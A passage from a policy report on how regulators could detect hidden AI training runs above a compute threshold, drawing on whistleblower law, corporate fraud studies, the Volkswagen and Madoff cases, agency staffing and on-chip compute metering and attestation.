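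A regulator can regain some control by choosing whom to interview. If 200 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a hidden run and the regulator questions 20 employees at random, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them knows. If only half of those who know would admit it, the chance of an admission is 64 per cent. If the company has limited the secret to 20 people, the chance of an admission falls to about 10 per cent. Interviewees don't have to make the first approach, and lying to a federal investigator is a crime in the United States, so interviews may get information from people who would never have contacted the regulator. Baker and colleagues add that if many employees routinely visit the inspector for the same length of time, managers cannot tell who disclosed something.

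### What corporate fraud shows

Fraud is the best-documented example of people inside companies keeping illegal secrets. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members submitted from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24 per cent of all the cases.

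The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it, whether one person, two people or a larger group took part. Five per cent of frauds lasted more than five years. The equal medians are evidence against the formula, which predicts that secrets shared by more people come out sooner. The comparison is imperfect because ACFE counted participants, not everyone who knew, and a group may include the people who run the controls.

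Most of ACFE's cases are also easier to uncover than a hidden training run would be. In 90 per cent of ACFE's cases, someone stole from the employer or misused its property, so the employer wanted to hear about it. A company that hides a run is protecting its own interests. The closest equivalents are frauds by owners and executives, which lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees, and false financial statements, which lasted 24. Of ACFE's whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a hotline, a third first told their direct supervisor, which would be little use if the supervisor had ordered the concealment.

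A 90-day run would be long finished after 23 months. Whistleblowers therefore suit a reporting duty better than a cap or pause.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the type of company a compute regulator would face. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13 per cent each, auditors in 10 and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, in 7. The figure for employees may be too low, because an insider may have secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst who then got the credit.

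All 216 cases came to light. To estimate how many frauds do not, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal in 2001. Its former clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, came under extra scrutiny from new auditors and suspicious investors. The economists compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse surfaced at these companies and at others. If both groups had cheated equally often and the extra scrutiny found every fraud, dividing the rate at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny finds. They estimate this share at 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds.

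If a third of frauds surface and employees expose 17 per cent of those, employees expose about 6 per cent of all frauds. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two results use different samples and definitions. It is slightly below the 8 per cent that the earlier example required, while the third of frauds that auditors, journalists, regulators and employees find together is about four times that requirement. Finding a third is encouraging for a reporting duty backed by a large fine, but a rule meant to prevent even one hidden run fails if it misses two out of three.

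### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that supervisors realised the engine could not meet the emissions limits due in 2007 and still give drivers the performance they wanted. They asked their engineers for software that would recognise an official test. The car then ran its full emissions controls only during tests and released far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, on the road. The engineers adapted a system from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, although Autocar reports that the system's makers had stressed that nobody should use it this way.

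Many people could have reported the cheating. Engineers objected to it in autumn 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told those present not to get caught. US prosecutors later charged the head of the department that developed the exhaust treatment, a supervisor responsible for quality and product safety, a liaison with the regulators, and the manager of the company's environmental office in Michigan, according to the US Department of Justice and Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. An outside engineering firm, IAV, also knew that the cars broke the limits. It had helped design and test the software, and it agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty. When cars in use developed faults in 2012, engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road. The carmaker responded by improving the software's ability to recognise a test.

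The discovery began outside Volkswagen, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure how clean American diesel cars were in ordinary driving. In 2013 the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The researchers had not been looking for cheating, and their report, published in May 2014, did not name the makers.

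California's air regulator then asked the company to explain. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but when the regulator retested the cars in 2015, the problem remained. American officials refused to approve the next year's models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against instructions from his superiors, told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. The company formally admitted it on 3 September, about nine years after the first decision. By then about 40 employees had destroyed documents. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted three years of probation with an independent monitor.

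The case is consistent with the formula. If 40 people had known throughout, and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting in any year, there would have been a 16 per cent chance that nobody reported in nine years. But the objections of 2006 suggest a better explanation than luck. Engineers complained to their own managers, and once a senior manager had overruled them, everyone in the room treated the matter as closed.

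Supporters of hardware mechanisms can point out that dozens of people in two companies kept the secret for nine years, that official inspections failed throughout, and that a physical measurement exposed it before any employee spoke. An employee confessed only once the measurement had put the company under pressure. Supporters of records can reply that a small university team made the decisive measurement with ordinary equipment on an unmodified car. Regulators then used powers they already had, and the threat of those powers, which included withholding approval, led to the confession.

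Both readings leave out that outsiders can test a car much more easily than a training run. Volkswagen had sold more than half a million of the affected cars in the United States, and anyone could rent a Jetta and drive it. Outsiders can't borrow a company's cluster, and the company may never release a model it trained in secret. The nearest equivalent to the road test is a measurement that the operator doesn't control, such as the building power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. The Volkswagen case is also a warning about meters inside chips, because the cars' own electronics produced the false result. A measuring device helps only if the company under inspection can't decide how it behaves.

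### What the law offers an AI whistleblower

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | None |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | None |
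| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill of May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and dangers to public safety, health or national security | None |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed by the Senate in May 2026 | People who report illegal chip exports | Export violations | 10 to 30% of the fines collected |

California's SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts to silence covered employees, or to punish them for going to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. But the law defines covered employees narrowly. A member of the safety team qualifies, but an engineer who only schedules training jobs may not. That engineer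 would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects anyone who reports a breach of the law to a public agency. SB 53 also does not require developers to report a compute figure, so an employee who sees a false internal total may have no breach to report.

Europe is stronger on this point because the AI Act requires a notice with a compute figure, and withholding it is a breach that a whistleblower can report. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous, encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal channels, and an employer that penalizes an employee who reported must prove that the report was not the reason. An authority that receives a report must normally give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. The main weakness is that the largest developers employ most of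 their engineers in the United States. Those engineers can use the tool but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would offer reinstatement and double back pay to anyone punished for reporting, and no contract could waive these rights. But because there is no federal compute threshold, a hidden run would not in itself break federal law, and the employee would have to show that the run was dangerous.

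The Stop Stealing our Chips Act is the only one of the four that would pay whistleblowers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of enactment, start investigating credible reports within 60 days, and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Federal employees acting within their duties could not claim awards. The House had not yet voted when the Senate passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not clear both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill covers chips that leave the country illegally, but not how chips are used domestically. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* proposes a similar whistleblower programme for unauthorised training runs.

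### Whether protection and rewards work

The evidence for protection alone is poor. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the job protection that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave American corporate whistleblowers in 2002. Among the employees in their cases who gave their names, 82 per cent said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. In 45 per cent of cases the employee stayed anonymous. The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent after new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The Enron scandal was also frightening auditors at the time, so the standards may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a legislature with limited political capital might do better to put a duty on a compute auditor than to add another clause against retaliation.

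Money seems to matter more. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Such cases are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the gap remained after the economists controlled for other differences between industries. Successful claimants collected an average of $46.7 million. This comparison between industries was not an experiment, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

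The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help to produce. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, from which Baker and colleagues infer at least $2 billion in fines. The programme therefore receives useful tips, though some whistleblowers might have come forward without payment.

The size of a percentage reward depends on the fine. Under California's cap of $1 million, a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be $100,000 to $300,000, which an engineer with several million dollars in company shares could easily ignore. The SEC pays rewards only when the penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million to €180 million. A government with a low cap could instead pay a fixed sum, for example from registration fees. Rewards may also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent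 evidence confirms the report. For compute, that evidence would usually be scheduler logs and invoices, so a reward scheme still needs the powers over records described earlier.

The US False Claims Act could reward employees who expose a hidden training run, without any new AI law. If the government bought AI services on condition that the supplier complied with a compute rule, a supplier that falsely certified compliance might be liable under the act, and an employee could sue on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered. This is an inference from how the act works in other industries, and no court has applied it to compute.

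### Fewer people in the room

AI may be reducing the number of people who could report a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues argue that as AI systems take over software engineering and research, fewer people may be needed to develop a model, and methods that rely on personnel will become less effective. They expect some people to remain involved, including senior managers, those who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee the systems in use.

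We can only infer how much this affects a domestic threshold, because nobody has counted the witnesses to an automated training run. If 40 people could do the work of GPT-4's 287, then at q = 0.5 per cent the chance of a report would fall from 76 to 18 per cent, even if all 40 could see the declaration. The effect would be smaller for a secret data centre, which would still need builders, electricians and suppliers. A run hidden under a false label at a known site needs no new construction workers, and automation replaces the researchers and engineers who would recognise the label as false. A smaller team is also easier to choose for loyalty, so q might fall along with n.

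Automation could also leave more evidence, though this too is inference. An AI system that plans experiments and writes training code usually works from written instructions, and the software around it can record every step. An auditor could quickly read decisions that a team of engineers would once have made in conversation. But the company holds these logs and can delete them, unless the law requires it to keep them in a form it cannot alter.

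Baker and colleagues mention a more speculative remedy, which is to require developers to train AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They point out that a company could remove this behaviour, although the people who removed it would become new witnesses. An unreliable system would also raise false alarms, and regulators would have to decide how much weight to give an accusation that no person backs.

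### Which schemes a hardware record would catch

If fewer people know about a hidden training run, or those who know stay loyal, a record they cannot alter becomes more valuable. Of ACFE's fraud cases, 28 per cent involved invented electronic files and 17 per cent involved deleted or withheld ones. But a hardware record helps against some insider schemes far more than others.

| What the insiders do | What a hardware record would add | What would still defeat it |
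|---|---|---|
| Delete jobs from the scheduler log | A count that includes the missing operations | Padding the declared jobs until the totals agree |
| Understate the total for a declared run | A higher figure, if the record ties chips to the run | Booking part of the run to another project |
| Label a training run as customer service | Nothing from a bare count; a signed record of the software might reveal training code | Training code disguised as something else |
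| Call work that counts "exploratory research" | Nothing | The scheme depends on purpose, which no chip records |
| Use chips without the feature | Nothing, except an unexplained gap in the inventory | Legacy chips and sites abroad |
| Tamper with the meter | Traces, if the device is tamper-evident | A flaw that the inspectors do not know about |

A meter is most useful when a company deletes its records of a training run. If a company with 20,000 chips erased a hidden run from its logs, it would have to explain why the chips had performed far more operations than the remaining jobs required. Without the meter, an auditor would have to infer the discrepancy from invoices, power bills and assumptions about utilisation. The company's obvious response would be to overstate the compute used by its other jobs, which would make more engineers' records false.

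False labels are harder to catch because the count is the same whichever label the company uses. A signed record of the software limits the company to programs that look legitimate but can still train a model. To detect such a program, someone would have to read the code and understand what the data were for.

Hardware mechanisms also make a hidden training run more likely to be reported, because defeating them takes extra accomplices. Baker and colleagues call these people spoofers, and few people have the skills. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. If a company that had kept its secret to 20 people needed ten such specialists, the chance of a report would rise from 10 to 14 per cent at q = 0.5 per cent. The calculated gain is small, but specialists brought in from outside would not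 share the company's loyalties, and a regulator could make sure that they all knew about the reward.

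## Whether the regulator has the staff and skill

Invoices, job logs, whistleblowers' reports and meter readings help only if an official can interpret them. Suppose a company answers a demand for a quarter's scheduler logs with 300,000 entries, labelled in its engineers' private shorthand. One entry, "eval-refresh", used 4,000 H100s for 40 days. The name suggests a model test, but tests seldom need that many chips for so long, and at the useful speed assumed earlier the job comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the European threshold. A lawyer who had never trained a model might miss this entry, which an engineer with that experience would ask about at once.

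A shortage of skilled staff is an argument for hardware mechanisms even if insiders are honest. An agency with broad legal powers but few engineers might find it easier to check one signed number from each chip than a large volume of logs. Whether this is true depends on how short of skill the agencies are and how much skill the hardware itself would require.

### Staff in Europe and Britain

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Politico's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a newspaper report from August 2026, says that 71 people work in the office's two enforcement units. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across both units during 2027, and a panel of 60 independent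 experts supports them. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, most staff in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds are better suited to testing whether a model can hack into a bank than to reconstructing a training run.

The trade site Forkast reported that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 providers. That leaves two or three people for each provider, and some of them have to read answers about copyright. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Senior posts have been slow to fill. When Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared, the office had no head of its safety unit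 and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as adviser.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire more technical people than the American centre, CAISI, has. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ because the reports use different American budgets, $15 million and $10 million respectively, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. But the institute has no direct regulatory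 powers, so it has no right to demand a developer's records.

### Staff in the United States

The American counterpart is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements, evaluations and standards, but not enforcement. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, and the higher figure of $15 million includes part of a federal loan.

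NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $16 million more for the centre and 34 new posts, compared with 93 positions across all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026. The new posts include AI researchers, evaluation scientists, computer scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but no auditors, forensic accountants or data-centre engineers. The centre would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. These plans fit an organisation that tests finished models, so the centre would need different staff to enforce a compute threshold. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams and said that none was hiring.

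The centre also has trouble acting independently. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in and the centre had stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October report that three senior officials would join the president's staff. ABC News notes that some people expect closeness to the president to raise the centre's prominence and perhaps its funding. For a compute regulator, that closeness would also bring the risk that skilled staff find a breach and their superiors prefer not to announce it, and a meter on the chip would not reduce that risk.

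The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency that drafted the 2024 reporting rule, is much larger and knows how to investigate companies. Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 585 funded positions there in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. But BIS has few engineers. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it requested 19 posts to add specialised engineers. For 2027 it requested 38, along with a rise in its total budget from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the engineers would serve as expert witnesses in criminal prosecutions.

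Enforcing a domestic compute rule would compete with export enforcement for the bureau's staff. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A manager with one spare engineer would probably assign that engineer to a smuggling case before a late compute notice.

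California and New York have assigned their AI laws to agencies that mainly do other work. In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general brings the cases. New York has placed its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That department at least has examiners who know how to check a company's records, but it will need people who can read a training configuration.

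### How many specialists the job needs

Checking compute under a reporting rule does not take a large staff. Suppose 15 developers exceed the threshold, the top of the range that the Commerce Department estimated for its proposed rule. Each year, four people spend six weeks auditing each developer, and two inspectors also visit it on eight random days. The audits take 360 weeks of work and the visits take 48, which together require between nine and ten full-time people. In NIST's request, pay and benefits for the new posts average about $203,000 per full-time year, so ten inspectors would cost roughly $2 million a year. If Europe had 30 developers to check, it would need about twenty inspectors.

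These numbers are assumptions, and a hostile company could triple the work. Even then the agency would need only dozens of people. The difficulty is hiring people with the right skills. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector. The highest salary in NIST's request is $169,279.

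### What went wrong in the Madoff case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has subpoena power, examiners and a legal right to inspect investment firms. It still failed to catch Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, before he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated why.

Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. One complaint arrived in several versions between 2000 and 2005, and the last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". A hedge fund manager wrote in 2003 that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns and doubted that he traded options in the volume he claimed. The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations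 but never checked with an independent third party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

That check would have been easy. When an American firm buys shares, an independent clearing agency, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), records the change of ownership. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number and assumed they would call the agency after the weekend. He later said, "I thought it was the end, game over," according to ABA Journal, but nobody called.

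| What happened | What was missing | The same mistake in a compute case |
|---|---|---|
| In 1992 examiners got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC | A basic audit method | Accepting a cloud bill that the developer forwards |
| Examiners drafted a request for independent trade data and never sent it, because the data would take too long to review | Time, and people used to such data | Not asking for job logs because nobody can process them |
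| A financial institution replied that it had seen no trading in the account, and nobody followed up | Judgement about what an answer means | Filing away a seller's figures that do not match the declared number of chips |
| Two SEC offices examined Madoff at once, and one learned of the other from him | Coordination | Two regulators questioning one developer separately |
| Staff accepted implausible answers from Madoff | Knowledge of the trade, and scepticism | Accepting that 4,000 chips spent 40 days on a test |

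None of the SEC's failures in the Madoff case came from a lack of legal power. The inspector general's team later obtained the clearing records by asking for them. Several private firms, which had no power to compel anyone, saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the staff on one examination had a background in general litigation and little experience of share and options trading. A branch chief disliked one persistent complainant so much that he declined a thick file of evidence. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections influenced anyone's work on the cases.

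The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this encouraged more of them to invest. A compute regulator that certifies totals it can't check could likewise lead people to trust a false figure more than they would on the developer's word alone.

The Madoff case is a single failure, so it does not show how often agencies waste their powers. It also does not count only against hardware, because it can be read as favouring records that reach the regulator automatically. If DTC had sent Madoff's holdings to a computer that compared them with his statements, the fraud would have surfaced without a curious examiner. A compute regulator could get the same benefit by requiring cloud providers to report automatically on large customers. When a developer owns its data centre, no outside body keeps independent records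 as DTC did, and a trustworthy meter would be the closest substitute.

### Power stations and trucks

Governments have required measuring devices before, when they did not trust the records of the people they regulated. The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limited the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued tradable permits for one ton each. At the end of the year, every plant had to hand in one permit for each ton it had released.

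The law therefore made large coal-burning units install continuous monitors in their stacks. The instruments measure the concentration of the gas and the flow of air, and a computer calculates the tons released each hour. The operator sends the hourly data to the EPA every quarter, and EPA software searches the reports for gaps and odd values. The operator tests the instruments daily against gas of a known concentration, and at least once a year a testing team puts a second set of instruments in the stack and compares the readings. If a monitor fails, the plant must report substitute figures that become less favourable the longer the failure lasts, so the operator loses money by leaving it broken.

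Compliance with the programme was close to 100 per cent every year, and annual emissions fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to below 9 million by 2007. The EPA ran it with dozens of people, although state agencies and the testing firms that plants hired did much of the work on site. The MIT economist Denny Ellerman and his colleagues estimated that monitoring made up about 7 per cent of companies' compliance spending in the first years. The devices were only part of the reason the programme worked so well. Low-sulphur coal became cheaper in the same period, and a plant without enough permits faced an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, many times the price of a permit.

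The monitors had to be so exact because companies traded the permits. If permits cost $150 and a plant released 10,000 tons but reported 9,000, it would save $150,000. Under-reporting would also lower the value of everyone else's permits. A compute threshold puts no price on each unit, so a developer far above it gains nothing by under-reporting its compute by 10 per cent, and the European rule accepts an error of 30 per cent. A closer parallel would be a national cap on training compute that companies could divide and trade, but no legislature has passed one. Even the Acid Rain Program let units that burned gas or oil calculate their sulphur emissions from the fuel they used, so Congress allowed a cheaper method than direct measurement where the estimate was reliable.

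Drivers and haulage firms have found ways around each version of the European tachograph, a device that records how long a truck driver has been at the wheel. It has been compulsory in most heavy trucks for decades, because EU law limits driving time and drivers used to falsify their logbooks. The first version used paper discs, and new vehicles since 2006 have had a digital one with encrypted data and personal driver cards. Some drivers put a magnet on the gearbox sensor so that the recorder registered a moving truck as parked. Others used a colleague's card or fitted electronics that fed the recorder false signals. Police see only the trucks they stop, so the number of cases they find does not show how common tampering is.

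The EU responded by redesigning the device several times, adding satellite positioning, magnet-resistant sensors and a radio link that lets inspectors pick out suspicious trucks from the roadside. The system also needs a network of approved workshops to check the units every two years, and the Commission's research centre runs the top-level authority for its digital keys. Tachographs are a better guide than stack monitors to what a chip meter might face, because a truck driver who wants to work longer is alone with the device and can tamper with it. Data centres are easier to police in one respect, because a compute inspector would have a few dozen companies to visit, whereas millions of trucks are on European roads.

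### Ways to get skill without hardware

Higher pay is the direct remedy, and it is cheap for a small team. A legislature could exempt a compute inspectorate of ten specialists from ordinary pay scales and offer each of them $500,000 a year, for a total of $5 million. This would be politically awkward because the inspectors would earn more than the ministers above them. Higher pay also does not guarantee that the money will be used well, since the SEC had enough lawyers but did not always use them well.

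Fees on developers could fund the salaries without depending on a yearly budget. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 so that it can hire reviewers, and the EU charges the largest online platforms for their supervision. If 15 developers shared the cost of a $20 million inspectorate, each would pay about $1.3 million, which is small compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. An agency funded this way could come to depend on the companies it supervises, so the law should set the fee by a formula that companies cannot negotiate.

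FedScoop reports that Kratsios proposed "tours of duty", in which specialists spend a limited time in government. Secondments from AI companies would bring current knowledge of how engineers organise a large run and where someone could hide one, but they would also give a competitor's employee access to a developer's most sensitive files. A secondee who hopes to return to the industry may be reluctant to antagonise companies there, and the removal of CAISI's director in April shows that ties to one company can also end an appointment. Retired engineers, academics and national-laboratory staff have fewer of these conflicts, but their knowledge goes out of date faster.

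Private auditors could replace much of the agency's staff. According to Transformer, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license organisations that audit AI developers. The bill would have required frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations. For audits of compute, the licence should require the auditor to see the scheduler logs.

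The known weakness of this model is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and a little more for consulting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit regardless of actual emissions. In an experiment with the state regulator, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

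A compute regulator could copy all three changes. With 15 audits a year, it could repeat two or three itself, which takes a few skilled people instead of ten. It would still need those few, because an agency has to be able to repeat an audit to judge whether the auditor is good. The pool of audit firms may also be small, and a firm that sells security or cloud services to AI developers has the same conflict of interest that Andersen had.

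### Whether hardware would need fewer experts

A meter would replace one skilled task, estimating how many operations the chips performed. The agency would still need engineers to match the count to a run and decide which operations the law covers.

The chips would also create new work for the regulator. Each chip would sign its readings with a secret key, and the regulator would have to know which keys belong to genuine chips, replace any that leaked, and decide how far to trust the manufacturer that installed them. When researchers found a flaw in the meter's software, the regulator would have to set a deadline for the repair and decide what to do with readings taken before the repair. This work requires hardware security specialists, who are scarcer than people who can read job logs and whom evaders would also need.

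Faults would take up staff time too. If a country had a million metered chips and one in 1,000 failed to report properly each month, the regulator would have 1,000 queries. At two hours each, they would occupy about 13 people, more than the ten inspectors in the earlier estimate. The Acid Rain Program made operators bear the consequences of missing readings. A compute rule could likewise count a chip that fails to report as running at full speed. Counting 1,000 H100s this way for 30 days would add about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to a company's total, a quarter of the European threshold. This would reduce the number of queries, but chance faults could push an honest company over the threshold.

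Supporting equipment also costs money. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that checking the location of exported chips would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The upper figure exceeds the entire appropriation of the American AI centre. The real cost may be lower, because a demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers, and chips that stay in one country would need fewer servers. Still, a hardware system is unlikely to ease the shortage at an agency that cannot find $2 million for inspectors.

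Hardware mechanisms reduce the need for skilled staff when the rule is simple and the number of chips is large. If chips enforce a limit themselves, inspectors don't have to review anything day to day, which matters when a cap covers thousands of operators. This helps less with a reporting duty that applies to 15 companies, because ten good auditors can know every one of them.

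## What hardware would add inside one country

Nvidia's H100 already tracks its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic with other chips. Engineers use these measurements to find out why a program runs slowly, and a regulator could use them too. A much stricter regulator could require a sealed processor beside every AI chip to check the chip's instructions and data. The mechanisms between these two differ mainly in how easily the chip's owner could falsify the results.

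### Counters already in the chip

A cloud provider could read the existing counters for each job and send the totals to the regulator without needing new chips. These totals would replace the estimated utilisation rate, which determined whether the earlier run of 60 million H100-hours crossed the American threshold.

Ansari suggests this approach for near-term domestic regulation where providers cooperate. He also considers it the weakest form of metering against cheating, because chipmakers designed the counters for debugging and the chip's firmware (its built-in software) gives access to them. A developer with its own data centre reads the counters itself, so it can falsify their totals almost as easily as it can file a false report.

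### Signed statements about software

Remote attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer burns into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash with its secret key. A regulator with the matching public key can confirm that the signed hash came from that chip and compare it with the hash of a known program.

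The software usually runs in a protected mode that keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were building training records this way. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the initial software, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

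Attestation would help the regulator check a declared run. If the signed settings and logs show a dense model with 500 billion parameters that processed 2 × 10^13 tokens, the regulator can calculate that the run used 6 × 10^25 FLOP without taking the developer's word for either number. But the developer chooses which jobs to run with attestation. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation makes records harder to falsify but does not stop anyone from using other software. To rule out a hidden run, the regulator would need records covering all of every chip's time.

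Scale has been another obstacle. Ansari reports a one-chip limit, but that comes from a 2025 source. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Rubin generation would extend protection to a rack of 72 chips. The earlier example of a 10^25 run used 1,500 newer chips, which would fill about 21 of these racks, so the protection would also have to cover the links between racks.

### A meter that the owner cannot reach

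On-chip metering protects the chip's operation count by keeping it where ordinary software cannot change it and signing each reading with the chip's own key, so the regulator can tell that a reading came from that chip. An H100 at the useful speed assumed earlier adds about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP to its count in 90 days. A regulator that read 37,000 of them before and after that period could subtract the first readings from the second and get a total of about 10^26 FLOP. Like any bare count, the total would not show which run the operations belonged to.

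Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would address this by recording what the chips did together. A separate guarantee processor sits on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip. The developer's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and the guarantee processor repeats a small random part of the work to check the answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to check one of that chip's 192 processing units. In one of the simpler versions they consider, the processor stores hashes of random snapshots of the chip's memory, and the developer must later produce snapshots that match. The logs could stay on site until an incident, like the data in an aircraft's flight recorder.

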